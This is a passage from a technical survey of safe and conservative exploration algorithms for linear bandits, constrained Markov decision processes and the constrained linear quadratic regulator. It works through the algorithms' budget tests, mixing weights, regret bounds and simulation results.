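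They also point out that a risk slightly above the limit causes only slightly more side effects. If doctors ignore violations smaller than some tolerance ε, the remaining violations under DOSS add up to order d² log² T/ε, and the algorithm doesn't need to know ε. The total can also stay this low when there are only finitely many actions, because the learner doesn't have to locate a boundary exactly.

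These guarantees cover only totals, though, so they don't protect the first patients. In the first round of the two-drug trial, all mixes of full length tie, so DOSS could choose one with a cost of 0.82, more than twice the limit. This risk is a strong reason to accept the factor Δ/Γ for a trial, or for a machine that a single bad action can damage. Soft enforcement is easier to defend when the harm is small and reversible, such as a temporary drop in the time users spend watching recommended videos.

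Simulations suggest that the violations can be substantial. Gangrade and Saligrama ran the soft sampling method, with one draw per round and no forced exploration, on the nine-dimensional problem where S-COLTS had no violations. After 50,000 rounds, the median regret was about 600 and the total violation was roughly 3,300, an average of 0.066 per round, or about a quarter of the limit of 0.27. One or two extra draws per round lowered the regret considerably and raised the violation slightly.

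Gangrade and colleagues tested a relaxed version of DOSS on a two-dimensional problem with one unknown constraint, in 30 runs of 10,000 rounds. Average regret was close to zero, although regret reached about 100 in rare runs. Violations larger than 0.05 had almost stopped after 5,000 rounds. They report that DOSS's violations were much better behaved than the regret of Safe-LTS, the strictly safe sampling method. This compares the size of violations with lost reward, so it favours DOSS only if a unit of harm is no worse than a unit of lost benefit.

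## Mixing a baseline action with exploration in conservative bandits

A company with a working strategy may worry more about losing revenue while an algorithm experiments than about a separate harm. A conservative bandit therefore places the limit on the reward itself. The learner is given a baseline action x0, such as the company's current way of choosing advertisements, with expected reward r = θ·x0. It may give up at most a fraction α of that reward. If the baseline earns 0.5 and α is 0.2, the learner must earn at least 0.4.

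This fits the earlier notation if we treat negative reward as the cost. Setting a = −θ and b = −(1−α)r turns the requirement θ·x ≥ (1−α)r into a·x ≤ b, and the baseline's safety margin is Γ = αr. The learner needs no separate cost measurements because each observed reward also measures the cost.

The requirement can apply to the running total or to each round. Wu, Shariff and colleagues introduced the cumulative version for separate arms in *Conservative Bandits* (2016), and Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extended it to linear rewards. It demands that, in every round t,

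θ·x_1 + … + θ·x_t ≥ (1−α)rt.

The round-wise constraint, which Khezeli and Bitar introduced in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, requires θ·x_t ≥ (1−α)r in every round t. It implies the cumulative constraint, but not vice versa. In most of these papers the baseline may change from round to round, for example with the customer, but we keep it constant for simplicity.

### CLUCB's budget test

The algorithm of Kazerouni and colleagues, CLUCB (conservative linear upper confidence bound), maintains a confidence ellipsoid for θ. In each round it finds the optimistic candidate x̃_t, the action with the highest upper confidence bound, without considering safety. Let n be the number of rounds in which it has played the baseline so far, and let z be the sum of all the optimistic actions it has played. It plays x̃_t only if

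nr + min v·(z + x̃_t) ≥ (1−α)rt,

where the minimum is over all vectors v in the ellipsoid. Otherwise it plays x0. The first term is the reward from the baseline rounds, which the learner knows. The second is the worst-case total for the optimistic actions, including the one it is about to play.

Suppose r = 0.5 and α = 0.1. The required total rises by 0.45 per round, so each play of the baseline adds 0.05 to the learner's budget. If rewards can't be negative, trying an unknown action uses up at most 0.45. The learner can therefore try the new action in the tenth round, after playing the baseline nine times. Those nine plays earn 4.5, which meets the required total for ten rounds even if the new action earns nothing.

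The learner recomputes the worst case in every round, so new data can raise the reward it credits to a past trial. Suppose the worst-case reward of the new action rises to 0.3. (A single noisy measurement would rarely raise it this much, but a large increase keeps the arithmetic short.) The learner can now credit the tenth round with 0.3, which covers the shortfall of two more trials at 0.15 each. After that, it has to play the baseline three times before each further trial. Once the worst case reaches 0.45, the new action no longer has a shortfall, and the learner can play it in every round.

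### Why the baseline plays come to an end

Let Δ be the reward gap of the baseline. An optimistic action looks at least as good as the best action, whose reward is r + Δ. Its worst-case reward may be lower than that, but the proof bounds the difference by four confidence widths. By the elliptical potential lemma, these widths sum to at most C√m over m optimistic plays, where C is of order d, up to logarithms. After n baseline plays and m optimistic ones, the budget is therefore at least

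αrn + (αr + Δ)m − C√m.

The test can fail only while this is negative. Since C√m − (αr + Δ)m is never larger than C²/(4(αr + Δ)), the number of baseline plays is at most about

C²/(4αr(αr + Δ)).

This number doesn't grow with T. The regret of CLUCB is of order

d√T + d²Δ/(αr(αr + Δ)),

up to logarithms, so caution adds only a constant to the regret of ordinary optimism. (The printed theorem divides by αr + Δ once too often, a misprint that Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*.) In the earlier bound for separate arms, as Kazerouni and colleagues note, the cost of caution grew with T.

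If r is unknown, the learner can use an upper confidence bound for the baseline's reward instead. The second term of the regret bound then has (αr)² in the denominator, which makes the term larger but still constant.

Kazerouni and colleagues simulated 100 arms in four dimensions, with the tenth-best arm as the baseline, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds each. CLUCB at first lost the same amount in each round because it was playing the baseline, then approached the performance of ordinary optimism. It never violated the cumulative constraint, while ordinary optimism did so in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small.

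### A less cautious test

CLUCB often plays the baseline for much longer than the constraint requires. Garcelon and colleagues tested a version for separate arms that could check the true running total instead of a lower bound. Its regret was almost the same as that of ordinary optimism, while the real algorithm's was much higher. The loose lower bound therefore caused most of the loss.

Their improved algorithm sums the rewards the learner received in its non-baseline rounds and subtracts an allowance for noise. This allowance grows like √m after m such rounds, whereas the one from the confidence ellipsoid grows like √(dm), where d is the number of dimensions. Suppose d = 100, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the learner has played the same action, of length 1, for 1,000 non-baseline rounds. With S = λ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the ellipsoid's allowance for error in the total reward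 is about 139, and the new one is about 33. The learner still needs the ellipsoid for the action it is about to play, because it has not yet received that reward.

CLUCB falls back on the baseline if the action with the highest upper confidence bound fails the test. Garcelon and colleagues instead choose the action with the highest bound among all those that pass, so the learner can often try something informative in rounds where CLUCB would play the baseline.

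The regret bound improves on CLUCB's only in its constants, but the measured gains are large. Garcelon and colleagues generated 70 problems with ten separate arms and ran each for a million rounds with α = 0.05. In the problem with the smallest improvement, the new lower bound alone reduced regret by 43%, the new choice of action alone by 12%, and both together by more than 51%. In a linear test with 30 actions in 100 dimensions, regret fell by 38% on the least favourable problem, entirely because of the new choice of action. On a dataset of joke ratings, regret was less than half of CLUCB's.

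They also relax the constraint so that it applies only at regular checkpoints, such as a manager's weekly review. Between checkpoints, the learner can fall short of the constraint if playing the baseline until the next one would earn enough surplus to make up the difference. If the checkpoints are far enough apart, the extra regret disappears from the bound. A learner that doesn't know when the checkpoints will occur must still satisfy the constraint in every round.

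### Switching over time and mixing within a round

In the budget example, the learner could afford the new action in one round out of ten when its worst-case reward was 0, and in one out of four when it was 0.3. In general, if the worst case is u, it can afford the action in a fraction

αr/(r − u)

of the rounds. This is the interpolation weight again, the safety margin divided by the rise in cost between the two actions. CLUCB applies the lever rule to the average over time, while an interpolating learner applies it to each action.

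Switching between the baseline and the new action gives the learner more information than mixing them in every round, as does choosing between them at random. One full-size trial in ten rounds gives ten times as much information about the new action as ten rounds with a weight of 0.1 on it. But the learner may earn nothing in a trial round, which is easier for an advertiser to accept than for a patient.

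Khezeli and Bitar compared CLUCB with their own algorithm, SEGE (Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation), in 250 simulated runs. CLUCB broke the round-wise limit early on, as its design allows. SEGE never did, but its regret grew faster at first.

### The largest safe weight on a random direction

SEGE and its successor SCLTS (stage-wise conservative linear Thompson sampling), which Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020) introduced in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, explore by mixing the baseline with a random vector. SCLTS plays

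x = (1−ρ)x0 + ρζ,

where ζ is a random vector of length 1 whose average is zero. The weight ρ has the same role as γ in the earlier sections, except that the learner fixes it before the first round. (In the earlier confidence bounds, ρ stood for the size of the noise.)

If θ has length at most S, the random direction can't contribute less than −S, so the expected reward of the mixture is at least (1−ρ)r − ρS. The learner needs this to be at least (1−α)r. Subtracting r from both sides and changing signs gives ρ(r + S) ≤ αr, and therefore

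ρ ≤ αr/(S + r).

This is the lever rule when the learner knows only that the candidate's reward is at least −S. If the baseline's reward varies, the learner uses that reward's smallest value in the numerator and its largest in the denominator.

In one of Moradipari and colleagues' simulations, θ = (0.5, 0.4) and the baseline is (0.6, 0.5), so r = 0.5. With α = 0.2 and S = 1, the largest weight on the random direction is 0.1/1.5, or about 0.067. The baseline contributes 0.467 and the random direction subtracts at most 0.067, which leaves exactly the required 0.4. The true θ has a length of only 0.64, so the reward never falls below 0.42, and it averages 0.467.

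SCLTS assumes a convex action set that contains every vector of length 1. SEGE's action set is an ellipsoid that can lie anywhere, and its random candidates are points on the surface. The rewards of two points in the ellipsoid can differ by at most S times its longest diameter, so the largest safe weight is the margin divided by that bound. In Khezeli and Bitar's simulation, the ellipsoid is a disc of radius 1, the baseline's reward is 2.24 and the threshold is 80% of that, so the margin is 0.448. Dividing it by 2 gives a weight of 0.224.

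SEGE also replaces the original baseline in the mixture with the action that has the highest pessimistic reward, when that action is certain to earn at least as much as the baseline's guaranteed reward.

### Why the directions are random

If the learner plays only the baseline action, it learns only about that action's direction. Mixing the baseline with one fixed vector would not help much, since the learner would then just repeat a slightly different action. The best action could lie anywhere, so the learner needs some data in every direction to find it.

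The smallest eigenvalue of V_t measures how well the learner has covered its least explored direction. Because ζ averages to zero and is independent of the baseline, the products of x0 and ζ in V_t tend to cancel, while the products of ζ with itself accumulate. If ζ is uniform on the unit sphere, n mixed plays raise the smallest eigenvalue by about ρ²n/d. With two dimensions and ρ = 0.067, raising the eigenvalue by 1 takes about 450 mixed plays. A fixed cycle of directions could work as well when the baseline is constant, but random directions also work when the baseline changes from round to round.

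### When SCLTS stops mixing

SCLTS stops once it knows enough to certify the best action x\*. For actions of length at most 1, the confidence width of x\* is at most β_t divided by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of V_t. The pessimistic reward of x\* is at most two widths below its true reward, r + Δ. It is therefore at least (1−α)r if

smallest eigenvalue of V_t ≥ (2β_t/(Δ + αr))².

When this holds and some action passes the pessimistic test, SCLTS uses Thompson sampling to choose among the actions that pass, much as Safe-LTS does. Otherwise it plays another mixture. A learner that doesn't know Δ can use any lower bound on it, including 0.

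The right-hand side grows only like log T, because β_t² does. Each mixed play raises the left-hand side by a roughly constant amount, so the number of mixed plays is also of order log T. It is approximately

4dβ_T²/(ρ²(Δ + αr)²).

Since ρ is proportional to α, this number rises steeply as the learner becomes more cautious. When the baseline is nearly optimal and Δ is close to 0, halving α multiplies the number by about 16.

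SEGE needs on the order of √T exploratory plays. Otherwise, it plays the action that looks best under the current estimate, without a random draw or uncertainty bonus. To keep the error of these greedy choices small, it requires the smallest eigenvalue to grow like √t and returns to exploring whenever the eigenvalue grows too slowly. SCLTS can stop its exploratory plays sooner because Thompson sampling continues to explore by itself. If a run grows from 10,000 to a million rounds, √T rises tenfold and log T rises by half.

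Both algorithms have total regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, so playing the baseline fewer times in SCLTS doesn't change the overall rate. The same applies to SCLUCB, a version that uses upper confidence bounds instead of random draws.

### The best action always satisfies the constraint

The best action earns at least as much as the baseline, so it always satisfies the conservative constraint. Its slack is

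θ·x\* − (1−α)r = Δ + αr,

which is even larger than the baseline's margin of αr. With a separate cost limit, as in the two-drug trial, the best action may have no slack at all.

Here the constraint restricts the learner only until it has certified x\*. The number of mixed plays depends on α, but no factor of 1/Γ multiplies √T. For separate costs, the lower bound that made such a factor unavoidable was proved with two trials in which a good arm's cost was either at the limit or just above it. When the cost is the lost reward, a good arm can't be near the limit, because an arm there is worse than the baseline.

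Moradipari and colleagues extend SCLTS to the constraint μ·x ≥ (1−α)μ·x0, where μ·x is a quantity separate from the reward and the learner receives measurements of it. They assume that the action with the highest reward also does at least as well as the baseline on this quantity, which rules out the difficult cases of the general cost problem. The assumption fails, for instance, if the baseline is a mild drug and the most effective mix is more toxic.

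They also revisit the problem that Safe-LUCB addresses. When the baseline action is no treatment, the mixture reduces to ρζ, a small random action like those in Safe-LUCB's exploration phase. Their bound of order √T, like Safe-LUCB's, covers only the case where the best action has positive slack.

### The SCLTS simulations

Moradipari and colleagues compared SCLTS and SCLUCB with SEGE on randomly drawn two-dimensional problems, with a unit disc as the action set, α = 0.2 and 100 runs. SEGE's regret grew faster at the start and varied widely from problem to problem, while that of the other two varied little. Over 10,000 rounds, SCLTS had lower regret for larger α, as the theory predicts. The number of baseline plays grew logarithmically over the first 1,000 rounds.

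In the example with a threshold of 0.4, the expected reward stayed above it in every round. The reward started close to 0.475, near the calculated average of 0.467. It rose as SCLTS began to play other actions within the 3,000 rounds shown.

That rise is hard to reconcile with the printed stopping rule. The best action in this example earns 0.64, so Δ + αr is 0.24, and β_t is at least 1 with S = λ = 1. The smallest eigenvalue must therefore reach at least 69. Each mixed play adds at most ρ² = 0.0044 in the direction perpendicular to the baseline, so SCLTS would have to mix for more than 15,000 rounds. The simulation probably used a looser rule, so its regret may be much lower than that of the algorithm as printed. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on the stopping rule, because SCLTS plays only mixtures and actions that pass the pessimistic test.

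### Many learners with one limit

Several later papers apply the round-wise constraint to larger settings. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) considers a network of N agents, each with its own reward vector. The agents want to maximise the average reward across the network without letting it fall below (1−α) times the baseline's in any round. One randomly chosen agent picks an action, and all the agents play it. Each agent can exchange data only with its neighbours, so they repeat the action for several rounds while they agree on the average result.

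The exploration rule is the same mixture with the same bound on ρ. Averaging over N agents divides the standard deviation of the noise by √N, and Afsharrad and colleagues give a regret of order d√(T/N), times a communication factor. In a moderately connected network, where a measure of how slowly information spreads is 0.5, 100 agents would need nine communication rounds after their hundredth choice.

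Increasing N reduces only the part of the regret that comes from noise. The formula for β also contains terms for estimation bias and disagreement between agents, which don't shrink as the network grows. The measured estimation error followed a similar pattern, falling by a factor of 3.1 (close to √10) from 1 agent to 10, but by only 7% from 100 to 1,000.

### Many related tasks

Lin and Moothedath (2026), in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, study K tasks whose reward vectors are combinations of the same few vectors. A film service, for example, might describe the tastes of thousands of users with a handful of common factors. If the number of factors k is much smaller than the dimension d of the reward vectors, the learner can pool data from all tasks to find the factors and then estimate only k numbers per task.

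The algorithm mixes the baseline with normally distributed random directions for about the first √T rounds. It then plays greedily and updates its estimates at a few fixed times. The greedy rounds are safe because the estimates are accurate, without a separate test of each action. In experiments with artificial data and film ratings, the algorithm satisfied the constraint and outperformed the methods it was compared with, including running SCLTS separately for every task.

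The stated regret is of order √(kKT), compared with dK√T for learning each task separately, but it depends on two strong assumptions. The bound contains the largest singular value of the matrix of reward vectors, which Lin and Moothedath treat as a constant. If the reward vectors keep the same length as the number of tasks grows, this value grows at least like √(K/k), and the bound becomes K√T, which would still be smaller than the bound for separate learning by a factor of d.

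The other, more serious assumption is that the chosen actions are independent normal vectors, which lets the losses of different rounds largely cancel in the proof. Greedy choices depend on earlier data, and since no action earns more than the best one, their losses can't be negative, so they can't cancel. Lin and Moothedath acknowledge that the assumption is restrictive after the first phase and leave removing it to future work. Until then, the √T rate is unproven for the algorithm's greedy choices.

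### Control groups and changing conditions

*Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (Das, Radji and colleagues, 2026) takes the baseline from the control group of an experiment. In the main example, farmers test new seeds or fertilisers over several seasons. Each farmer weighs the results differently (one may care most about yield, another about water use), and the weather changes how noisy the results are but not their averages. The expected result for each farmer in each season should be at least 1−α times that of the control policy, which may choose at random among the available treatments.

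Dri-MED draws one treatment from a finite list rather than mixing treatments, and it lowers the probability of any treatment whose pessimistic reward estimate falls below the threshold. This penalty grows when the learner's estimates indicate violations. Enforcement is soft because an unsafe treatment can still have a positive probability. The expected number of violations is of order d, up to logarithmic factors, and the regret grows like log² T when there is a fixed gap between the best treatment and the others.

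The learner doesn't need to know any safe treatment in advance. At least one treatment on the list must do as well as the control policy's average, but the learner has to find out which, and may give early participants a bad one in the process.

In simulations with ten users, five treatments and 1,000 seasons, Dri-MED stopped violating the safety constraint after an initial period. The four other algorithms violated it throughout and had much higher regret. But none of the four includes a safety constraint, so the comparison doesn't show how Dri-MED would perform against CLUCB or SCLTS.

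## Mixing policies in reinforcement learning

A bandit learner's action affects only the current round, but in reinforcement learning an action also affects the situation the learner faces next. The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step the learner observes a state, such as the stock in a warehouse, and chooses an action, such as the size of an order. It then receives a reward, incurs a cost and moves to a new state, whose probability depends on the current state and action. In the episodic version, the process restarts after every H steps. A policy specifies the probability of each action in each state at each step.

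A safe policy π0 can replace the safe action, and a promising policy π̃ can replace the candidate. But there is more than one way to mix two policies, and some mixtures incur a higher cost than either policy alone.

### One coin per step or one coin per episode

A learner goes left or right at each of two steps and receives a penalty of 1 if its two actions differ. The policies "always left" and "always right" both avoid the penalty. The learner also avoids it by flipping a coin before the episode to choose one of these policies and following that policy throughout. The more obvious way to mix them is to average their action probabilities in every state, but the learner then flips a new coin at each step, so its actions differ half the time.

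| Policy | Left, left | Left, right | Right, left | Right, right | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One coin per step | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| One coin per episode | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

With weight γ on "always right", the step-by-step mixture has an expected cost of 2γ(1−γ). If the limit is 0.4, both original policies have a margin of 0.4, but the mixture exceeds the limit for every γ between 0.28 and 0.72. The weight formula fails here because the expected cost of an episode contains products of action probabilities from different steps, so it isn't linear in those probabilities.

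### Occupancy measures

The cost is linear in a different description of the policy. Let q_h(s,a) be the probability that the learner is in state s and takes action a at step h. These numbers form the policy's occupancy measure, and adding them over the steps gives the expected number of visits to each state-action pair. The expected cost of an episode is

Σ q_h(s,a) c_h(s,a), summed over all steps, states and actions,

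where c_h(s,a) is the expected cost of taking action a in state s at step h. With one coin per episode, the occupancy measure of the mixture is γq̃ + (1−γ)q0, so its cost is the weighted average of the two policies' costs. The argument for interpolating between actions then works again, with q in place of x and c in place of a.

A policy that depends only on the current state and step can also produce this mixture. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) gives the conversion. In state s at step h, the learner takes action a with probability q_h(s,a) divided by the sum of q_h(s,b) over all actions b. This weights each original policy by how often it reaches the state. In the two-step task, only "always left" reaches the state that follows a left turn, so the converted policy always goes left there.

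A set of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure if it matches the starting state and if, at each later step, the probability of being in a state equals the probability of arriving there. These conditions are linear, so the set of occupancy measures is convex. When the transition probabilities are known, the learner can find the best safe policy by solving a linear program.

The conversion requires knowing the transition probabilities, while flipping one coin per episode does not. As with lotteries over treatments, the limit holds only on average. If the coin selects an unsafe candidate, the learner follows it for the whole episode. Bura and colleagues warn that a system with such a guarantee could still enter harmful states a small fraction of the time, which may be unacceptable in settings such as a power grid.

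### Conservative exploration when actions have lasting effects

A learner can also alternate between whole policies, as CLUCB alternates between actions. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues study this in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), where the learner must nearly match the reward of a baseline policy. At every time t, the expected total reward of the policies played so far must be at least (1−α) times what the baseline would have earned by then.

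The constraint treats the sequence of chosen policies as fixed and averages only over the states and rewards that could follow. Three other versions were considered and rejected. Comparing long-run average rewards would ignore how a policy performs before it settles down. Comparing the rewards actually received would be too strict, because even the best policy can fall behind through bad luck. Averaging over everything the algorithm might have done would require many runs, and the learner has only one.

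In a bandit, each return to the baseline adds to the learner's budget, but in reinforcement learning it may not, because the effects of earlier actions can persist in the state. Suppose a factory's baseline policy earns 0.5 per step and α is 0.1, so the required total rises by 0.45 per step. An experiment breaks a machine, and the factory earns nothing during the ten-step repair. Even if the learner returns to the baseline at once, its budget falls by 4.5. After the repair, the baseline adds only 0.05 per step to the budget, so recovering the loss takes another 90 steps.

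The algorithm, CUCRL2, runs in phases and keeps the same policy throughout each phase. Before a phase, it finds an optimistic policy and calculates a pessimistic long-run reward g for it. It also calculates an allowance u for the effect of the starting state, so that the policy's expected total over T steps is at least Tg − u. Write g_b and u_b for the baseline's known values. The learner plays the optimistic policy only if

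Σ [T_j(g_j − (1−α)g_b) − u_j] − (1−α)u_b ≥ 0,

where the sum covers all past phases and the proposed one. Otherwise it plays the baseline for that phase. Since it doesn't know in advance how long a phase will last, it limits each phase to one step more than the previous one and uses that maximum if the proposed policy might reduce the budget.

(The printed test subtracts g_b instead of (1−α)g_b for past phases. Taken literally, playing the baseline would never build a budget and the learner would never explore. The printed version also omits the proposed policy's own allowance.)

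Because of the allowances, short visits to the baseline don't increase the budget. In the main experiment, g_b is 0.565 and u_b is 0.651. With α = 0.05, each baseline step adds 0.028, so a baseline phase must last 24 steps to produce a net increase.

CUCRL2 has regret of order √T, like the unconstrained algorithm it builds on, UCRL2. But the number of steps on which it follows the baseline can also grow like √T, whereas CLUCB's bound on baseline plays doesn't grow with T. The proof requires that every policy eventually reaches every state, and the bound increases with the longest expected time any policy takes to get from one state to another. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this dependence.

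If the process restarts after each episode, a bad state can't outlast the episode. Each policy then works like a bandit action whose expected reward is the policy's expected episode reward. The number of episodes that use the baseline policy grows only like log T, and the denominator in its bound is nearly the same as CLUCB's, which is αr(αr + Δ).

The main experiment simulates a warehouse that holds up to six items and faces random demand. The best policy earns 0.603 per step, slightly more than the baseline. Results are averaged over 100 runs of 70,000 steps. CUCRL2 at first lost as much as the baseline, then mixed in optimistic phases and eventually behaved like UCRL2. The transition took longer for smaller α. CUCRL2 never violated the constraint, while UCRL2 violated it in a significant share of the first 15,000 steps. To get a tighter budget, Garcelon and colleagues re-evaluated all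 past policies with the latest data, a change their regret proof doesn't cover.

### A safe policy in a constrained Markov decision process

In a constrained Markov decision process, the limit applies to a cost separate from the reward. The policy's expected total cost must be at most b in every episode. This problem resembles a safe linear bandit whose actions are occupancy measures, except that the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities and so can't tell which occupancy measure a policy has. From here on, S is the number of states, A the number of actions and K the number of episodes.

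In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) assume the learner knows a safe policy π0 with cost c0 and margin Γ = b − c0. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, estimates the cost and transition probabilities of each state-action pair. After N visits to a pair, each estimate has a confidence width β of order 1/√N. The pair's pessimistic cost is its estimated cost plus (1 + HS)β. The first β covers the error in the estimated cost. The remaining HSβ covers errors in the transition probabilities, because each of the S next-state probabilities may be off by β, and each error can change the remaining cost by up to H per unit of probability.

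The learner plays π0 until the pessimistic cost of π0 falls below the midpoint between c0 and b. From then on, it uses a linear program to pick the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those with a pessimistic cost of at most b.

Mixing appears only in the regret proof, as with OPLB. The best policy π\* may not pass the test, so the proof flips one coin per episode to choose between π\* and π0. At least half of π0's margin remains after its cost is estimated pessimistically. If the pessimistic cost of π\* exceeds its true cost by D, the lever rule allows a weight on π\* of at least

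(Γ/2)/(Γ/2 + D) = Γ/(Γ + 2D).

A reward bonus proportional to 1/Γ makes up for the reward that the mixture loses. Since the linear program searches only over policies that depend on the current state and step, the proof replaces the coin-flip mixture with the policy of this kind that has the same occupancy measure under the estimated transitions.

With probability at least 1−δ, OptPess-LP never exceeds the limit, and its regret is of order H³√(S³AK)/Γ, plus a term for the episodes spent on π0 that depends on K only through logarithms. If no safe policy is known but the learner knows a cost below b that some policy achieves, a second algorithm keeps the total violation bounded by a constant. However, Liu and colleagues let episodes below the limit offset those above it in this total, so it is a weaker measure than the total violation used for DOSS.

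DOPE (doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration) lowers the regret to order H³S√(AK)/Γ, an improvement by a factor of √S. It gives a reward bonus and also plans with the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data. Planning this way could make an unsafe policy look safe, so DOPE adds a penalty to the cost of each state-action pair that is at least as large as the extra cost that could arise because the true transitions are less favourable. The safety guarantee holds with probability at least 1−5δ. DOPE's regret proof also mixes the occupancy measures of the safe policy and the best policy, but the learner never plays the mixture.

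Bura and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a small task with three states and on a simulated video stream, where the limit restricts use of a fast but expensive connection. Neither algorithm exceeded its limit in 20 runs. On the video task, OptPess-LP used the safe policy for so long that its regret kept growing linearly, while DOPE's had begun to level off. Bura and colleagues credit the second source of optimism for this difference, but the algorithms also used different confidence widths. DOPE's widths depend on the estimated variance of each transition. Transitions in the three-state task are deterministic, so the variance is zero and DOPE's transition widths shrink like 1/N instead of 1/√N.

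The effect of the widths can be large. Suppose a problem has five states, two actions, ten steps and a million episodes, with certain transitions, a deterministic π0, Γ = 2, δ = 0.01 and correct cost estimates. Under OptPess-LP, the pessimistic cost of π0 must come within 1 of its true cost before the learner can try another policy. After a million episodes it still exceeds the true cost by 2.7, so the learner has used only π0. With DOPE's widths, π0 passes DOPE's test after about 34,000 episodes.

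Both regret bounds depend on the margin of the safe policy that the learner happens to know. Zuo and Stradi remove this dependence from the √K term by searching for a safer starting point.

### A limit at every step

A limit on the expected total cost of an episode lets low-cost steps offset high-cost ones. Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, instead require the expected cost of each action to be at most b at every step and in every state. They describe each state-action pair by a vector of d features, φ(s,a), and assume that its reward, its cost and the next-state probabilities are all linear in these features. The learner knows a safe action a0(s) for each state.

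The segment now runs between two feature vectors in the same state. The available vectors must form a star-convex set around that of the safe action, as in a bandit, so for every available action a some available action has the features

γφ(s,a) + (1−γ)φ(s,a0(s)).

Because the model is linear, this action has the same expected reward, expected cost and next-state probabilities as a coin flip between a and a0(s). The problem in the two-step task doesn't arise, since the limit applies to each step separately and the mixture's cost at each step is the average of the two actions' costs.

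In each state, the SLUCB-QVI algorithm chooses the certified action with the highest optimistic value, including expected future rewards, rather than interpolating. Amani and colleagues state a regret of order κ√(d³H⁴K), where κ depends on the safety constraints. If the cost of a safe action is unknown, the learner first plays that action repeatedly to estimate its margin, as OPLB does.

In 2025, Roknilamouki and colleagues found an error in the regret proof. The learner's value function, which gives the estimated future reward from each state, depends on the same data the learner uses to estimate future rewards. The confidence bounds must therefore hold for every value function the algorithm could produce. To show this, the proof picks a limited number of functions such that every possible value function is close to one of them. Without a safety limit, this works because a small change in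 the estimated values of actions causes only a small change in the value of the best action. With a limit, the set of permitted actions also depends on the data, which the original proof ignored.

Suppose the cost limit is 0.5 and the safe action has zero cost and zero value. The best action has a value of 1 and a pessimistic cost of 0.499, and the next-best action has a value of 0.2. If a slightly different estimate raises the best action's cost to 0.501, the learner can no longer use it, and the value of the state drops from 1 to 0.2. In a star-convex set, the learner can instead use the best action with a weight of 0.5/0.501, or about 0.998, so the value hardly changes.

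Roknilamouki and colleagues use this property to repair the proof. For a safe action with zero cost, so that Γ = b, they obtain a regret of order

(1 + 1/b)√(d³H⁴K log(1/b)).

The repair adds only a factor of √log(1/b), which is about 1.5 when the limit b is 0.1 and 2.1 when it is 0.01. The method for action sets with gaps needs its initial phase of random safe actions for the same reason. Once the cost estimates are accurate enough, small changes no longer make large parts of the permitted set appear or disappear.

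### The constrained linear quadratic regulator

The April 2026 algorithm of Hutchinson and colleagues, which moves an optimistic covariance matrix toward the one that results from doing nothing, does play an interpolated policy. It controls a system whose state is a vector x_t that changes according to

x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + noise,

where u_t is the control input and the learner doesn't know the matrices A and B. The aim is to minimise a quadratic cost in the state and the input. This is the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory. Here the states and inputs must also satisfy linear limits, each with probability at least 1−δ at every time step. The system runs continuously, without restarts.

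The safe starting point is to apply no input, which must keep the system stable and satisfy all the limits with some slack. If applying no input isn't safe but the learner knows a linear controller that is, the learner can run that controller permanently and learn what input to add to it.

The covariance matrix of the state and input has the same role as the occupancy measure. The expected quadratic cost and the steady-state condition are both linear in this matrix. Each probability limit in effect caps a variance. For instance, an input with mean zero stays below 1 with probability 95% if its variance is at most 0.37.

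For example, in a known one-dimensional system where 87% of the state carries over to the next step and the noise has variance 1, the state has a variance of 4 with no input. A candidate controller that cancels the carry-over reduces this to 1 but needs an input variance of 0.75, about twice the cap of 0.37. The weight on the candidate's covariance is therefore 0.37/0.75, or 0.49, which gives a state variance of about 2.5.

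To find the controller that produces this mixture, the learner divides the covariance between input and state by the variance of the state, much as it divides occupancy measures to recover a policy. The resulting controller cancels only 17% of the state, rather than about half of the candidate's 87%, and adds random noise to the input to make up the rest of the input variance. Multiplying the candidate's response by 0.49 would work better in this example, giving a state variance of 1.24 and an input variance of 0.23. But the variances aren't linear in the strength of the response, so the weight formula can't be used to certify that shortcut in general.

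A change of controller takes time to affect the state's covariance, and the limits also apply during the transition. The algorithm therefore closes only a fraction of order 1/√T of the gap to its new target at each step. It estimates A and B from data with a delay of order log T. Given the history up to that point, the controllers used since then are fixed and the state is normally distributed, which makes it possible to prove that the limits hold at each step.

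For sufficiently long runs, the algorithm satisfies every limit with the required probability at each step, and its regret is of order √T with probability at least 1−δ/T. The constant in the regret bound grows polynomially as the slack at the starting point shrinks. The best earlier rate for systems with several dimensions was T^(2/3), which is ten times √T for a million steps, ignoring constants. That work required the limits to hold for every disturbance within a bounded range, so the new result doesn't settle whether √T is achievable in several dimensions under that stricter rule. The probability δ applies to each step separately, as it does to each patient in the dosing model of Dragazis and Pacchiano.
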